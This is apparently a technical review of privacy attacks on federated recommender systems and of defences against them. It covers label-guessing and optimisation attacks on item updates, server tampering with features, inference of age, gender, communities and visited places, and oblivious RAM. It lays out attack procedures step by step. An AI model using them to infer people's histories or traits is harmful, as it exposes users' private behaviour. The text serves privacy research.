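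A larger batch averages the gradient over more examples. In an image classifier, this mixes the examples because they all affect the same parameters, but in a recommender each item has its own embedding, so averaging mostly just makes the gradients smaller. With the two example items in one batch, their gradients become (−0.13, −0.17) and (0.18, 0.24). Averaging does mix examples in the gradients of a scoring network's weights, but the server can ignore those and look at the gradients of the item embeddings.

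These complications make simple inspection ineffective, but much of the information remains in the update. A server can instead guess the labels, simulate the phone's training and check whether the result matches the update. *RAIFLE* (Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, 2025) used this approach on a system with neural scoring, 20 passes of Adam and four negatives per chosen item, and recovered nearly all the labels. The item embeddings alone were sufficient.

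### Cover items and partial updates

A phone can hide from the server which items a person interacted with by adding random items to its update solely as cover. Negative samples, whose main purpose is to train the model, also provide cover.

Wu and colleagues give each cover item a random gradient, drawn so that the cover gradients have the same average, spread and correlations as the real ones. The correlations matter because real gradients in a dot-product model all lie along the user embedding, and a cover gradient made of independent random numbers would not.

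They chose 1,000 cover items per phone. Prediction errors were lowest with no cover items, and a small number raised them more than a large number did, because many random gradients tend to cancel out when the server combines them. But more cover items mean larger downloads and uploads.

The server may still be able to identify a cover gradient that lies on the right line. Suppose it has worked out that the user embedding is (0.6, 0.8), and a fourth item has the embedding (0.5, 0.5). The item's score is 0.7 and its probability is 0.67. If the phone had trained on this item, the gradient would be either −0.33 or 0.67 times the user embedding. A random multiple such as 0.3 matches neither, so the server can tell that the item is cover. In a rating model, the server can check whether the gradient implies a whole number of stars. Wu and colleagues use a more complex model and add noise to the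 whole update, which makes such checks much less reliable.

*Federated Social Recommendation with Graph Neural Network* (2021) calculates cover gradients instead of drawing them at random. The phone predicts a rating for each cover item, rounds it, and trains as though the user had given the rounded rating. A prediction of 3.8 becomes a 4, for an error of 0.2. The resulting gradients are consistent with possible ratings, but the prediction error for a cover item is never more than half a star. Real ratings often differ from predictions by more than that, so without added noise, the largest gradients would still point to items the user had rated.

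In *Federated Hash Projected Latent Factor Learning*, phones split their updates into random fragments and exchange some of them before uploading. The server receives mixtures and can't trace a fragment to the phone it came from, but phones must handle pieces of one another's updates.

Sending only some of a model's parameters can directly expose which items a person has interacted with, so it isn't necessarily safer than sending all of them. *Secure Federated Submodel Learning* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) explains why a large shop would still want to do it. Alibaba's marketplace Taobao had about two billion products, and their embeddings would take up 134 gigabytes even with only 18 numbers each. Someone with 100 products in their history needs only 100 of those embeddings. But to update them, the phone must tell the server which ones they are, which reveals the products in the person's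 history.

Encrypting the gradient values alone does not hide which items a user rated. In one version of the system by Chai and colleagues, phones send encrypted gradients for rated items only, which conceals the ratings but not the items. In the other, phones send an encrypted gradient for every item, with zeros for the unrated ones. This conceals both but takes much longer.

Niu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the phone leaves out some real products at random and adds others as cover. The cover products have gradients of zero, which would normally reveal them, so the scheme relies on secure aggregation to show the server only sums across phones. The phone makes a random decision about each product once, remembers it and bases its later choices on it. If it chose new cover products every round, the server could identify the real ones because they would recur more often.

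## Recovering a user's interactions from updates

After Chai and colleagues showed that item gradients can reveal ratings, other researchers tried to hide the rated items among random ones. *Spattack* (2025) describes two such systems. In FedRec, phones also send gradients for randomly sampled items, and in FedRec++, some phones help remove the noise this adds. In systems that learn from implicit feedback, negative samples hide the chosen items in a similar way. Since 2023, several teams have tested whether a server can still identify the items a person chose.

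### Guessing the labels and checking them

Yuan and colleagues ran the first systematic test. Their attacker is a curious server that receives the item embeddings each phone returns. It also has the learning rate and the ratio of negative samples, but not the user's embedding or interactions.

Suppose an update covers 100 items, of which the user chose 20. The attack works like this:

1. The server compares the returned embeddings with the ones it sent out and lists the 100 that changed.
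2. It picks 20 of them at random, labels those as chosen and labels the rest as negative samples. On average, 4 of the 20 are right, as are 68 of the 100 labels overall.
3. It trains a shadow model on these labels, starting from the same item embeddings as the phone but with a random user embedding.
4. It compares each item's embedding in the shadow model with the one the phone returned, and keeps the labels of the 20 items that match most closely.
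5. It guesses new labels for the remaining items, trains again, and repeats until it has found 20 chosen items.

A close match suggests a correct label because training tends to move chosen items and negative samples in opposite directions. The server can save an update and attack it later, so the phone's owner cannot detect the attack.

Yuan and colleagues attacked two federated recommenders. Fed-NCF feeds the user and item embeddings into a small neural network. Fed-LightGCN first blends the user's embedding with those of the items the user interacted with. In both systems, each phone trained for 20 passes, with four negative samples for each item its user had interacted with. The last three columns of the table give F1 scores.

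| Dataset | Users | Items | Average interactions per user | Random guessing | Attack on Fed-NCF | Attack on Fed-LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K (films) | 943 | 1,682 | 106 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Steam-200K (video games) | 3,753 | 5,134 | 31 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Amazon (phones and accessories) | 13,174 | 5,970 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

The attack flags about as many items as the user chose, so its precision and recall are both close to its F1 score. If someone had watched 100 films, a score of 0.59 would mean the server identified about 59 of them and wrongly flagged about 41 others. That is a serious leak, but the server could not be confident about any single film. The weakest result, 0.39, is only slightly better than the 0.33 an attacker would get by flagging every item in the update.

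Sorting the returned embeddings into two clusters and treating the tighter cluster as the chosen items was also tested, but scored only 0.15 to 0.32. This comparison somewhat overstates the main attack's advantage, because the clustering used the embeddings themselves, while most of the information about labels is in how the embeddings changed.

When the researchers divided the MovieLens users into 20 groups by number of interactions, the attack worked better on the groups with fewer interactions. Using a service only occasionally therefore doesn't protect someone from this attack, although there are fewer interactions to recover.

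Fed-LightGCN leaked less than Fed-NCF on all three datasets. Yuan and colleagues think this is because its private user embeddings store more of what the model learns. They found that user embeddings changed much less during training in Fed-NCF than in Fed-LightGCN. If the user embeddings, which stay on the phone, barely change, most of what the model learns about the person has to be stored in the parameters the phone uploads.

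In a further test, the server had a list of the most popular 10% of items and was more likely to label those as chosen in its first guess. This improved the attack in most cases. Most operators would know which items are popular from sales or viewing figures.

### Where "over 90%" comes from

Descriptions of this attack sometimes give a much higher success rate. The survey by He and colleagues, for example, gives an accuracy of more than 90% at inferring interactions, but that figure comes from a preliminary experiment in which the attacker already had every label except one.

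In that experiment, the researchers picked one random item from each user's training data. They trained one model with the item's true label and another with the label reversed, keeping all the other labels correct. They then checked which model's embedding for the item was closer to the one the phone had produced. The closer embedding came from the model trained with the true label for 94% to nearly 100% of users with Fed-NCF, and for 80% to 91% with Fed-LightGCN.

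The experiment shows that a label detectably changes an item's embedding, but not that a server can recover a user's whole history, because a real attacker starts with no labels. Accuracy also makes the attack look more successful than it is. If four in five items are negative samples, an attacker who always answers "not chosen" is right about 80% of the time, which matches the lowest result.

### Solving for the labels

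The attack by Yuan and colleagues detects a bad guess when an item's embedding doesn't match, but it then guesses again at random. If it keeps a wrong label early on, that label distorts every later round.

RAIFLE, the attack by Pham and colleagues, instead calculates how to improve each guess. It treats each label as an unknown that can be any number between 0 and 1, simulates the phone's training with the current guesses, and measures how far the simulated update is from the real one. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the labels instead of the model, moving each label slightly in the direction that would shrink the gap.

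In the earlier example, the phone of a user with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) sent the gradient (−0.26, −0.34) for an item with a predicted probability of 0.57. If the server tries a label of 0.5, its simulation gives (0.04, 0.06), which is too high. Raising the label lowers both numbers, and at a label of 1 the simulated gradient matches the real one, so the user must have chosen the item.

A real server does not have the user embedding, so RAIFLE solves for it at the same time as the labels. This is feasible because the server has far more information than it needs. With 100 items and 64 numbers per embedding, it receives 6,400 changed numbers and has to find only 100 labels and the 64 numbers of the user embedding. Gradient descent avoids trying every combination of labels, which would be infeasible because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 items from 100.

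Pham and colleagues tested RAIFLE on the same kind of neural recommender as Fed-NCF, with the same embedding size, network layers and number of passes. Without any tampering by the server, RAIFLE's F1 score was 0.98 on MovieLens-100K, compared with 0.59 for the earlier attack, and 0.92 on Steam-200K, compared with 0.67. For someone who had watched 100 films, a score of 0.98 corresponds to missing about two of them and wrongly including about two others.

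The attack failed badly for a few users. On Steam, the median AUC was 1.000 and the mean was 0.960, with a standard deviation of 0.19. With that mean, a standard deviation so large is possible only if the attack did worse than chance for some users, ranking their negative samples above the items they chose. It may sometimes have converged on a solution with the two groups swapped. The researchers ran the attack only once per user, and a server could rerun it from different starting points or use item popularity to check which group is which.

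The comparison between the two attacks isn't exact, because Pham and colleagues took the earlier attack's scores from the original paper and did not rerun it. Their version of the Steam data is also different, with 12,393 users averaging about 10 interactions, while Yuan and colleagues' has 3,753 users averaging 31. But the MovieLens data is the same in both, and the gap in scores there is too large for small changes in the set-up to explain easily.

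A more important limitation is that Pham and colleagues gave each user a newly randomised model, which resembles the first round of federated training. They did not test updates to a model already trained on data from thousands of people. They also did not test RAIFLE on Fed-LightGCN, which had leaked less, so it is unclear whether RAIFLE would do as well on that system.

### What a tampering server can gain

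RAIFLE succeeds on recommenders partly because each item has its own embedding, and therefore its own part of the update. In federated learning to rank, by contrast, a search engine sends each phone a list of results, each described by features such as how well it matches the query. The phone trains a small shared model on which results the user clicked and returns the changes. Every click affects the same few weights, so it is harder to work out which results the user clicked.

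A tampering server can undo this mixing by changing the features. Suppose a model has two weights, and a search returns two pages that both have the features (0.5, 0.5). In the simplest kind of ranking model, each page adds its prediction error times its features to the gradient. Each weight's gradient is then half the sum of the two errors, so the server learns only the sum. If the server instead gives the pages the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first weight's gradient is the first page's error and the second weight's is the second page's. A negative error means the user clicked that page.

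Pham and colleagues call this method fingerprinting. The server has to plan which features to set to zero for each item, and the zeros are easy to spot. So their main experiments replaced all the features with random noise, which makes every item distinctive without planning.

The test used two public collections of web-search data, MQ2007 and MSLR-WEB10K, with simulated clicks. Each phone trained on several queries, each with up to ten results. The table gives the AUC for simulated users who were browsing for information.

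| Dataset and model | Queries per phone | Original features | Noise in place of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ2007, linear model | 4 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| MQ2007, linear model | 16 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| MQ2007, neural network with 16 hidden units | 16 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, linear model | 12 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, linear model | 48 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, neural network with 16 hidden units | 48 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

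On MSLR-WEB10K, a server that tampered with the features could recover most of the clicks, while a curious server that left them alone would have learned almost nothing. The linear model has only about 136 weights, one per feature, so 48 queries with up to 480 results produce many more unknown labels than observed numbers. The tampering server's attack still reached an AUC of 0.80. Larger models gave that server more numbers to work with but did not help the curious one.

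The gain depends on how many features the server can change. With 48 queries on MSLR-WEB10K, replacing half the features left the AUC between 0.50 and 0.52. Replacing three quarters raised it to between 0.65 and 0.70 for the linear model, but to no more than 0.55 for the neural networks. On MQ2007, which had fewer items to separate, replacing half the features raised the AUC to between 0.67 and 0.86.

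A server can also influence features that it doesn't send directly. In another experiment, phones received images and computed the features themselves with a fixed vision model. The researchers made small changes to the images, some of them subtly visible, so that the model would produce features resembling noise. This raised the attack's AUC from 0.78 to 0.92 in one of the harder settings. In many others it made little difference, because the original images already leaked almost as much, and in a few it made the attack slightly worse.

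Tampering makes the operator's own recommender worse, because a model trained on noise is bad at ranking. The server can limit the damage by targeting a few people and discarding their updates. Even when 20 to 40 of 100 users received random features and the server kept their updates, ranking quality fell by only about 5% to 10%. Tampering also takes little computing. Altering a batch of 256 images took about five minutes on one older graphics processor, and the operator could reuse the images for every target.

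Phones could catch this by comparing checksums of the features they receive. But different people receive different items, and the comparison would have to avoid revealing who saw what. It would also fail if the server sent everyone the same altered features. Looking for suspicious data works against fingerprinting, but a server can make noise harder to recognise by blending it with real features.

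Honest services also routinely change item features to test improvements, so a change is not in itself evidence of an attack. A server can tamper in more noticeable ways, by altering the shared model's weights or structure so that updates reveal more, or by filling a training round with fake participants to isolate one real person's contribution.

### Using more than one update

Solving for labels is harder when the update doesn't contain enough information to determine a single answer. Chai and colleagues addressed this by writing equations for two successive updates. *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to optimisation attacks. Its method, MGradInv, searches for training data that would produce the gradients from several steps at once.

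Deng and colleagues argue that earlier attacks reconstruct data inaccurately because they assume the server can see the whole model, when the user embedding is private. With only one gradient, an attack can produce a wrong combination of user embedding and training data that fits almost as well as the right one. The researchers found that adding gradients from other steps reduced reconstruction errors.

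MGradInv still worked when the gradients were up to 230 steps apart, so a phone that takes part only occasionally may still provide usable pairs. The attack would not work on a phone that takes part only once, which is what Avent and colleagues expect in large deployments. A service that regularly trains new models might select the same phone many times over the years, but combining updates from separate training runs would be harder for the server and may not be possible.

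MGradInv was most effective early in training and became less so as the model converged. This makes sense because a model that predicts someone's choices well makes small errors and so produces small gradients. This decline suggests that RAIFLE's scores of 0.92 and 0.98, which came from randomly initialised models, may be close to the best a server could achieve. Updates late in training would probably reveal less, but a curious server could save the early ones.

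An attacker can also add information by using data from other people. He and colleagues describe CiCo-MIA, an attack by Chen and colleagues that uses interaction data from several clients to train a shadow recommender resembling the target. It then tries to separate the effect of a particular interaction from everything else that could explain the model's behaviour. For example, a film's embedding may look as though someone watched the film because it is popular among people with similar tastes. The attack estimates what would have happened without that influence and removes it.

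CiCo-MIA therefore needs real interaction data, which Yuan and colleagues deliberately withheld from their attacker. An operator that used to train in the cloud would probably have plenty, but one that had never collected histories would need volunteers or a suitable public dataset. He and colleagues caution that the attack may depend on how representative this data is. The server also does more than observe, because the attack adjusts how it combines updates to balance the attack's success against the quality of recommendations. When phones added noise to their updates, the attack kept only about 30% of its original performance.

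### Two systems with low attack scores

Two papers from 2026 report much less leakage, but both test different systems with simpler attacks.

*FedCRF* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets online shops learn from one another without sharing customer records. Each client is a whole shop or product category with 14,000 to 39,000 customers. The clients upload embeddings of the products' text descriptions and keep their customers' histories on their own servers.

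Guo and colleagues tested privacy with an attacker who intercepts one product's embedding and finds the products with the most similar embeddings. The attacker then guesses that the people who interacted with those products also interacted with the first product. The attack's F1 scores were between 0.009 and 0.054, which the researchers interpret as effective protection.

These scores are much lower than 0.98, but the attacker here is searching among thousands of customers rather than the items in one person's update. In the kitchen data, an average product has about 14 customers out of 18,028. Picking 14 people at random would give an F1 score of about 0.0008, so the attack's best score of 0.013 is roughly 17 times as high. The attack is still poor, since nearly all of its guesses are wrong.

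The test also leaves out the attacks most likely to work, which compare a client's embeddings before and after training, simulate the training or solve for labels. Its attacker must also know who interacted with the similar products. The result is some evidence that similar product descriptions do not identify customers, but little evidence of what updates from individual phones reveal.

The other system, proposed in *Federated Recommender Agents* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), replaces numerical updates with text. Each user's device runs a recommender agent powered by a small language model. The agent studies the user's recent choices and writes a short note describing the situation before a choice, the direction the user then took, and a possible reason. A note might describe someone with a steady interest who chose more of the same because familiar things had worked well before. The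 agent has instructions to leave out specific items and personal preferences. A larger language model on the server combines everyone's notes into shared advice, which the agents use to make recommendations.

To test whether a note reveals the items behind it, the researchers used a model that measures similarity in meaning to compare the note's text with the title and category of every item in the catalogue. They then calculated what share of the items behind the note were among the ten closest matches. They tested ten notes from each of 100 users per dataset. The users' histories came from real Amazon reviews.

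| Method | CDs and vinyl | Musical instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random items | 0.71% | 0.88% |
| Ten items closest to the full note | 1.22% | 3.00% |
| Ten most popular items | 3.85% | 7.87% |

Each note draws on around ten items, and the attack recovers about one item for every eight notes about CDs and one for every three about musical instruments. The notes contain some information about the items, since the attack beats random choice, but an attacker would recover more by guessing the bestsellers without using the notes.

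The researchers also used two language models to look for notes that named an item outright, then checked the notes the models flagged. The larger model found 6 such notes among 2,117 about CDs and none among 1,569 about musical instruments. The smaller model found none in either set. The rate for CDs is low, at about 0.3% per note, but an agent that keeps writing notes would probably name an item eventually, and anyone who could read that note would learn the title without needing an attack.

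These results are encouraging for text, but the attack is much less sophisticated than RAIFLE. It uses one note at a time and does not combine the text with item popularity. A server could collect all of a person's notes and analyze them with a capable language model. Even if this did not identify a single album, it might reveal a good deal about the person's habits and tastes.

### How well the results apply to real services

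These experiments used small datasets, let the server inspect individual updates, and simulated the phones. Some of these limitations weaken the results more than others.

The size of the datasets probably matters least. The attacks by Yuan and Pham and their colleagues examine one person's update at a time, and the only candidates are the items in it, so adding more users or products to the service would not make that update harder to read. The length of a person's history could matter more, because Yuan and colleagues found longer histories harder to attack. MovieLens users averaged 106 films, while someone who watches short videos may watch that many in an evening. But a real phone might train only on what its owner has done since the last round, which would keep the number of interactions in each update small.

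The strongest results require access to individual updates. The server has this access in plain federated training, but secure aggregation is meant to prevent it, so the scores of 0.92 and 0.98 do not apply to a system that uses secure aggregation properly.

The effect of using simulated phones is harder to judge. In these experiments, every phone completes its training as the attacker expects. Real phones can run out of battery or lose their connection, and they may process their data in an order the server can't predict. RAIFLE relies on reproducing the training closely, so such differences would presumably lower its scores. The ranking experiments are even less realistic, because a program generated the clicks. In the image test, it clicked each image with a probability of one half.

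Simulations can also make an attack look weaker than it would be in practice. RAIFLE begins by assuming that every item in the update is equally likely to be one the user chose, and it uses a single update. A real operator would often have sales figures, public reviews and several updates from the same phone, and could use them to improve its guesses.

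## Inferring traits, communities and places, and what other participants can learn

A server can learn sensitive facts from updates, such as someone's age or which users often visit hospitals, without recovering a list of items. In peer-to-peer training, other users can try to infer the same facts because they receive models trained on one person's data.

### Age and gender

Zhang, Yuan and Yin (2022), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks*, tested whether updates reveal a user's age and gender. Their attacker is a curious server that also knows these traits for 10% of users, who might have sold the information or entered it when they signed up. The attack works like this:

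1. The server calculates the gradients from each of these users' updates.
2. It trains a small neural network to predict the user's age group or gender from the gradients.
3. It applies the network to the updates of everyone else.

On MovieLens-100K, the attack's F1 score was 0.53 for three age groups and 0.68 for gender. The scores on MovieLens-1M were almost the same. When the server had the traits of 20% of users, the MovieLens-100K scores rose to 0.56 and 0.71.

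The researchers compared the attack with random guessing, which is easy to beat when one group is much larger than the others. About 71% of the people in MovieLens-100K are men, so a better baseline is to answer "man" every time. The paper does not say which version of F1 it used, and the choice matters a great deal:

| Way of calculating F1 for gender | Answering "man" every time | Reported score of the attack |
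|---|---|---|
| Men as the class to find | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| All answers pooled, which equals accuracy | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Average of both classes, weighted by size | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Plain average of both classes | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The attack beats this baseline under two of the definitions and loses under the other two. About 57% of the people in MovieLens-1M are under 35, so always guessing "under 35" would also be more accurate than the age result of 0.52. The updates probably contain some information about these traits, since the attack mostly improved with more known users and got worse when phones added noise, but the scores don't show how much information.

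There is a bigger question about the experiment, because the recommender on the phone took age and gender as inputs. The phone represents gender as two numbers, a 1 for the user's gender and a 0 for the other. Each number multiplies its own column of parameters, which the phone uploads. A column multiplied by zero has no effect on the predictions, so its gradient is zero. According to the paper's equations, a server could read the user's gender from which column changed, without training a classifier or already knowing any users' traits.

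The experiment thus understates how much this particular design leaks. It is also weak evidence about recommenders that never use age or gender, where a server would have to infer them from behaviour. This is possible in principle: earlier researchers predicted gender from film ratings alone, and a server that first recovered a user's films could do the same.

People differ in which traits they mind revealing. *User Consented Federated Recommender System Against Personalized Attribute Inference Attack* (Hu, 2023) proposes letting each user choose which traits to protect, since protecting every trait for everyone makes recommendations less accurate than necessary.

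### Finding people with particular tastes

An attacker may also start with a topic and look for the people interested in it. *Inferring Communities of Interest in Collaborative Learning-based Recommender Systems* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2023) calls this community inference. The attacker chooses target items, such as political videos or clinics, and uses each person's model to score them. The people whose models give the highest average scores are the suspected community.

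The attack takes little computation because the attacker does not have to simulate anyone's training. If user embeddings stay on the phones, the attacker trains a user embedding for an imaginary person who likes all the target items, then combines it with each set of item embeddings received.

One demonstration used New York check-ins from Foursquare, an app for recording visits to places, to test whether a federated server could identify people who often visited health-related places. The attack picked out three users who made at least 68% of their daily visits to such places, compared with 6.7% for users overall. The server could also estimate which hospitals they visited. People who visit hospitals that often may work there, so an insurer that treated them as ill could be wrong as well as intrusive.

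For the main tests, the researchers used each user's training history in turn as the target list. They defined the true community as the 50 users whose histories overlapped most with that list, and measured accuracy as the share of those 50 that the attack found. They compared federated training with gossip training, a form of peer-to-peer training in which each participant sends its model to randomly chosen neighbours and averages the models it receives with its own. Each participant had three outgoing neighbours at a time, which changed periodically.

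The table gives results for a recommender similar to matrix factorisation. Gowalla is another check-in app.

| Attacker | MovieLens-100K | Foursquare | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server that receives whole models | 57.4% | 44.9% | 57.3% |
| Server, when user embeddings stay on phones | 39.4% | 40.1% | 41.0% |
| One gossip participant | 14.6% | 7.1% | 11.0% |
| Random guessing, for communities of 50 | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.0% |

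(The paper lists 3.6% and 5% as the chance levels for Foursquare and Gowalla, but these do not match communities of 50.)

The server learned far more than any single participant did. The second row is the most relevant to ordinary federated recommenders. In this version, the phones also limited how far the item embeddings could move, as Yuan and colleagues had proposed, but the server still found about 40% of each community.

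The choice of model also mattered. With a recommender that predicts someone's next destination from distances between embeddings, the server found 18% of the community on Foursquare and 32% on Gowalla. A gossip participant found 5.8% on both, which is close to chance. But this model also gave worse recommendations, so part of the difference may arise because it had learned less about people's tastes.

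The tests favour the attacker in two ways. Each score comes from the round in which the attack worked best on average, and a real attacker would not know which round that was. The target list was also a real person's history, which may describe a community better than a short list of items chosen by hand.

Belal and colleagues also tried to find communities with the other kinds of attack. On MovieLens, a simple membership inference attack that counted how many target items each person had probably trained on found at most 36% of the community, compared with 57% for the new attack. A classifier trained on simulated users' gradients, much like the one for age and gender, found 40% of one randomly chosen community, compared with 62% for the new attack. They attribute this to it being easier to tell whether a model favours an item than whether it trained on that item. The new attack can therefore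 flag a person as interested in a topic even if they haven't interacted with any of the target items.

### Inferring visited places

Despite the low scores for gossip participants, a neighbour could still use one person's model to infer where that person has been, as Long, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Physical Trajectory Inference Attack and Defense in Decentralized POI Recommendation*. They attacked two systems that recommend places. In one, similar users exchange their models. In the other, they exchange only their models' predictions on a public set of anonymous visit histories.

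The attacker is another participant who also has anonymous histories from a public dataset. The attack has four steps:

1. If the attacker has only predictions, they train an imitation model to make the same predictions on the public histories.
2. They identify the parts of the city the target has visited by looking for regions whose embeddings have moved furthest from their random starting values.
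3. For each place in those regions, they find five anonymous histories that include it, run them through the target's model and average the outputs.
4. A small neural network uses this average to predict whether the target visited the place. The attacker has already trained it on a public model whose training data is known.

The third step uses the places that people tend to visit on the same outings. If someone regularly goes to a clinic, the café next door and the nearest station, the embeddings of all three places may contain traces of the clinic visits.

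Long and colleagues tested the attack on check-ins from Foursquare and Weeplace in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. After filtering, the Foursquare dataset had 7,507 users, who averaged 162 check-ins each, and the Weeplace dataset had 4,560 users, who averaged 203. The table gives F1 scores.

| Attack | Foursquare, models shared | Weeplace, models shared | Foursquare, predictions shared | Weeplace, predictions shared |
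|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting embeddings into two clusters | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Adapted version of the attack by Yuan and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Attack by Long and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Choosing places at random scored only 0.04 on Foursquare and 0.08 on Weeplace. Sharing predictions instead of models made the attack somewhat less accurate, but a neighbour could still infer many of the places a person had visited. The attack recovers a set of places, not the route or the times of the visits, although the paper's title includes the word "trajectory".

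The researchers gave the attacker in these tests a lot of help by providing 15% of the histories from the same dataset, chosen so that every place appeared at least once. A real attacker might have to rely on older data or data from another app. The paper suggests building artificial histories when there are too few real ones.

The researchers also tried to hide selected places, mostly ones that few people visited. When they reset a single place's embedding before sharing the model, the attack still had an F1 score of 0.32 to 0.40 for that place, which supports the idea that the embeddings of nearby or related places carry information about it. A better method was to train the phone's model against a copy of the attack until the hidden places looked no different from unvisited ones. This lowered the score to between 0.14 and 0.16 with little effect on recommendations. Hiding up to ten places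 made recommendations only slightly worse, but hiding 20 made them noticeably worse.

Place recommenders that rely on a server are also vulnerable. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes VLIA, a 2024 attack that infers visited locations in federated systems. VLIA combines place embeddings with information about how close together the places are, and it works even when the system adds random noise.

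Someone who never sees an update may still be able to attack the finished model. *Where have you been?* (2023) presents an attack that queries a trained place recommender to determine whether a given user's visit to a location was in its training data. The attacker doesn't know the user's exact history before the visit, so they vary the times and places in their queries.

### Does removing the server remove the risk?

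Users receive each other's individual models in peer-to-peer training, but normally see only the combined model in federated training. The difference between two versions of the combined model still contains everyone's updates. If only two phones took part in a round, each could subtract its own update and recover the other's. With hundreds of phones, a participant would learn only the total of everyone else's updates. Neither Belal et al. nor Long et al. measured what a participant could infer from that total.

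Belal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the choice between a server and peers. The federated server was 4 to 6 times as accurate as a single gossip participant when it received whole models. Part of the reason is that the server receives everyone's model at the same stage of training. A gossip participant receives models at different stages, so a model may score the target items higher only because it has trained for longer.

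Gossip participants can narrow the gap by working together. On MovieLens, accuracy rose to 25% when 5% of participants colluded, 31% when 10% did and 45% when 20% did. In this dataset, 20% is about 189 accounts, which one person might be able to create if sign-up is free and the system doesn't check for fakes. To compare models received at different times, the colluders used a running average of each person's models. Without the averaging, the 20% group found only 18% of the community.

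Keeping user embeddings private made collusion much less useful, and the 20% group found only 16%. It barely reduced a single participant's accuracy on MovieLens, from 14.6% to 14%.

Removing the server therefore reduced what any one observer could learn about communities, but it increased the number of possible observers. Gossip training might suit a user who distrusts the operator, but it might not suit someone worried about a colleague, a former partner or another user nearby, especially in a place recommender that matches people with similar movements. Some peer-to-peer systems still rely on a server to match neighbours, so the operator may still have a role.

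### Identifying someone from a personalised model

Even when the user embedding never leaves the phone, a tampering server may be able to recover it. London proves this in *PAC Identifiability in Federated Personalization* for a simple recommender that uses the user embedding and an item embedding to predict whether someone likes an item. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that after a reasonable number of requests, the server can very probably build a copy of the private model that makes nearly all the same predictions.

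The server first sets every item embedding to zero, so every item scores zero and the model predicts a 50% chance that the user likes it. With logistic loss, the gradient is then −0.5 times the user embedding for a liked item and +0.5 times the user embedding for a disliked one. If the user embedding is (0.6, 0.8), one liked item gives (−0.3, −0.4) and four disliked items each give (0.3, 0.4). The total is (0.9, 1.2), which points in the same direction as the user embedding. The server can use that direction to predict every like and dislike exactly as the phone's model would.

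The method works if the server knows that the person likes fewer than half of the items in their training data. The same imbalance arises from negative sampling when there are several negatives for each chosen item. A random batch may contain more likes than dislikes, so the server repeats the request and adds up the results. If p is the share of items the person likes, B is the number of items in each batch and δ is the acceptable chance of failure, the server needs at least this many requests:

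2 × ln(1/δ) ÷ (B × (1 − 2p)²)

For batches of ten items and a 1% chance of failure, the attack needs two requests if the person likes 10% of the items and 24 if they like 40%, so people with selective tastes are easier to attack. The phone's user embedding does not change during the attack, because its gradient depends on item embeddings that are all zero. The server can then restore the real item embeddings, and the recommender works as before.

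London presents this as a mathematical construction, not a practical attack. A phone could easily detect that every item embedding was zero, and the proof does not cover neural recommenders. Adding random noise to each update does not prevent the attack in principle, because the noise averages out over enough requests.

Recovering someone's model in this way does not reveal their name. The missing name matters mainly when a system removes account details or passes models through other participants, because most services already know which account sent an update. To identify the person behind an anonymous model, an attacker would need outside knowledge of that person's tastes, as with the Netflix records. The attacker could then score the known items with every model and pick the model that ranks them highest, which amounts to community inference applied to one person.

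Belal and colleagues did not test communities that small, but their attack on a federated server still found 49% of the members when they reduced the community size from 50 to 10, compared with 1% for random guessing. A model is harder to match to a person than a Netflix record, because it also gives high scores to items the person never chose. Place recommenders probably carry the greatest risk of identification. If an attacker can infer from a model that its owner visits a particular office, gym and primary school, a colleague may be able to work out whose model it is.

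## What requests, downloads and recommendation lists reveal

Even if a phone's model updates revealed nothing to the server, the rest of its traffic could still reveal a lot. The phone has to download item embeddings before training, get a list of candidates before ranking them, and load a video before playing it. Any of these requests can show which items interest the user.

### Downloading part of the item table

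The server keeps item embeddings in a table with one row per item. With 10 million items and 64 four-byte numbers per row, the table takes up about 2.6 gigabytes. Downloading it would take about seven minutes at 50 megabits per second, and the phone would need a new copy for each round of training. The rows for 100 items take up only 26 kilobytes.

As in the Taobao example, though, requesting only those rows reveals which items they belong to. Researchers call the record of these requests an access pattern. Encrypting the connection does not hide the pattern from the server, which has to look up the rows. Even if the lookup runs inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the server's processor, the operator may be able to see which memory addresses the program reads.

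*FEDORA* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposes hiding the access pattern with oblivious RAM (ORAM), which stores a table so that someone watching the storage can't tell which row a program reads. A common version spreads the encrypted rows over a binary tree and assigns each row to a random path from the root to a leaf. To read a row, the program fetches everything on its path, takes out the row, assigns it to a new random path, and writes the old path back with fresh encryption. An observer sees the program read and write a random path every time, even if it reads the same row twice.

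In FEDORA, a sealed program called the controller handles the phones' requests. Suppose several phones together request rows 42, 7, 42, 38, 42 and 38. The round then goes like this:

1. The controller combines the requests and removes duplicates, which leaves rows 7, 38 and 42.
2. It randomly chooses how many rows to read, usually a number close to three. Here it chooses four.
3. It moves the three rows from the main table, on a solid-state drive, to a smaller buffer in memory, and makes one dummy read. Both the table and the buffer use ORAM.
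4. It sends each phone the rows that phone requested.
5. The phones train on them.
6. The phones return their gradients, and the controller adds these up in the buffer.
7. It uses the totals to update the rows and writes them back to the main table.

Step 2 includes a random choice because the number of distinct rows read can also leak information. If the controller read only one row for 100 requests, the operator would know that everyone had requested the same item. Reading a row for every request, including duplicates, would avoid this but take much longer.

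FEDORA's compromise is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much one piece of data can change what an observer sees. If the phones request d distinct rows, the probability that the controller reads i rows is proportional to:

e^(−ε × |d − i| ÷ 2)

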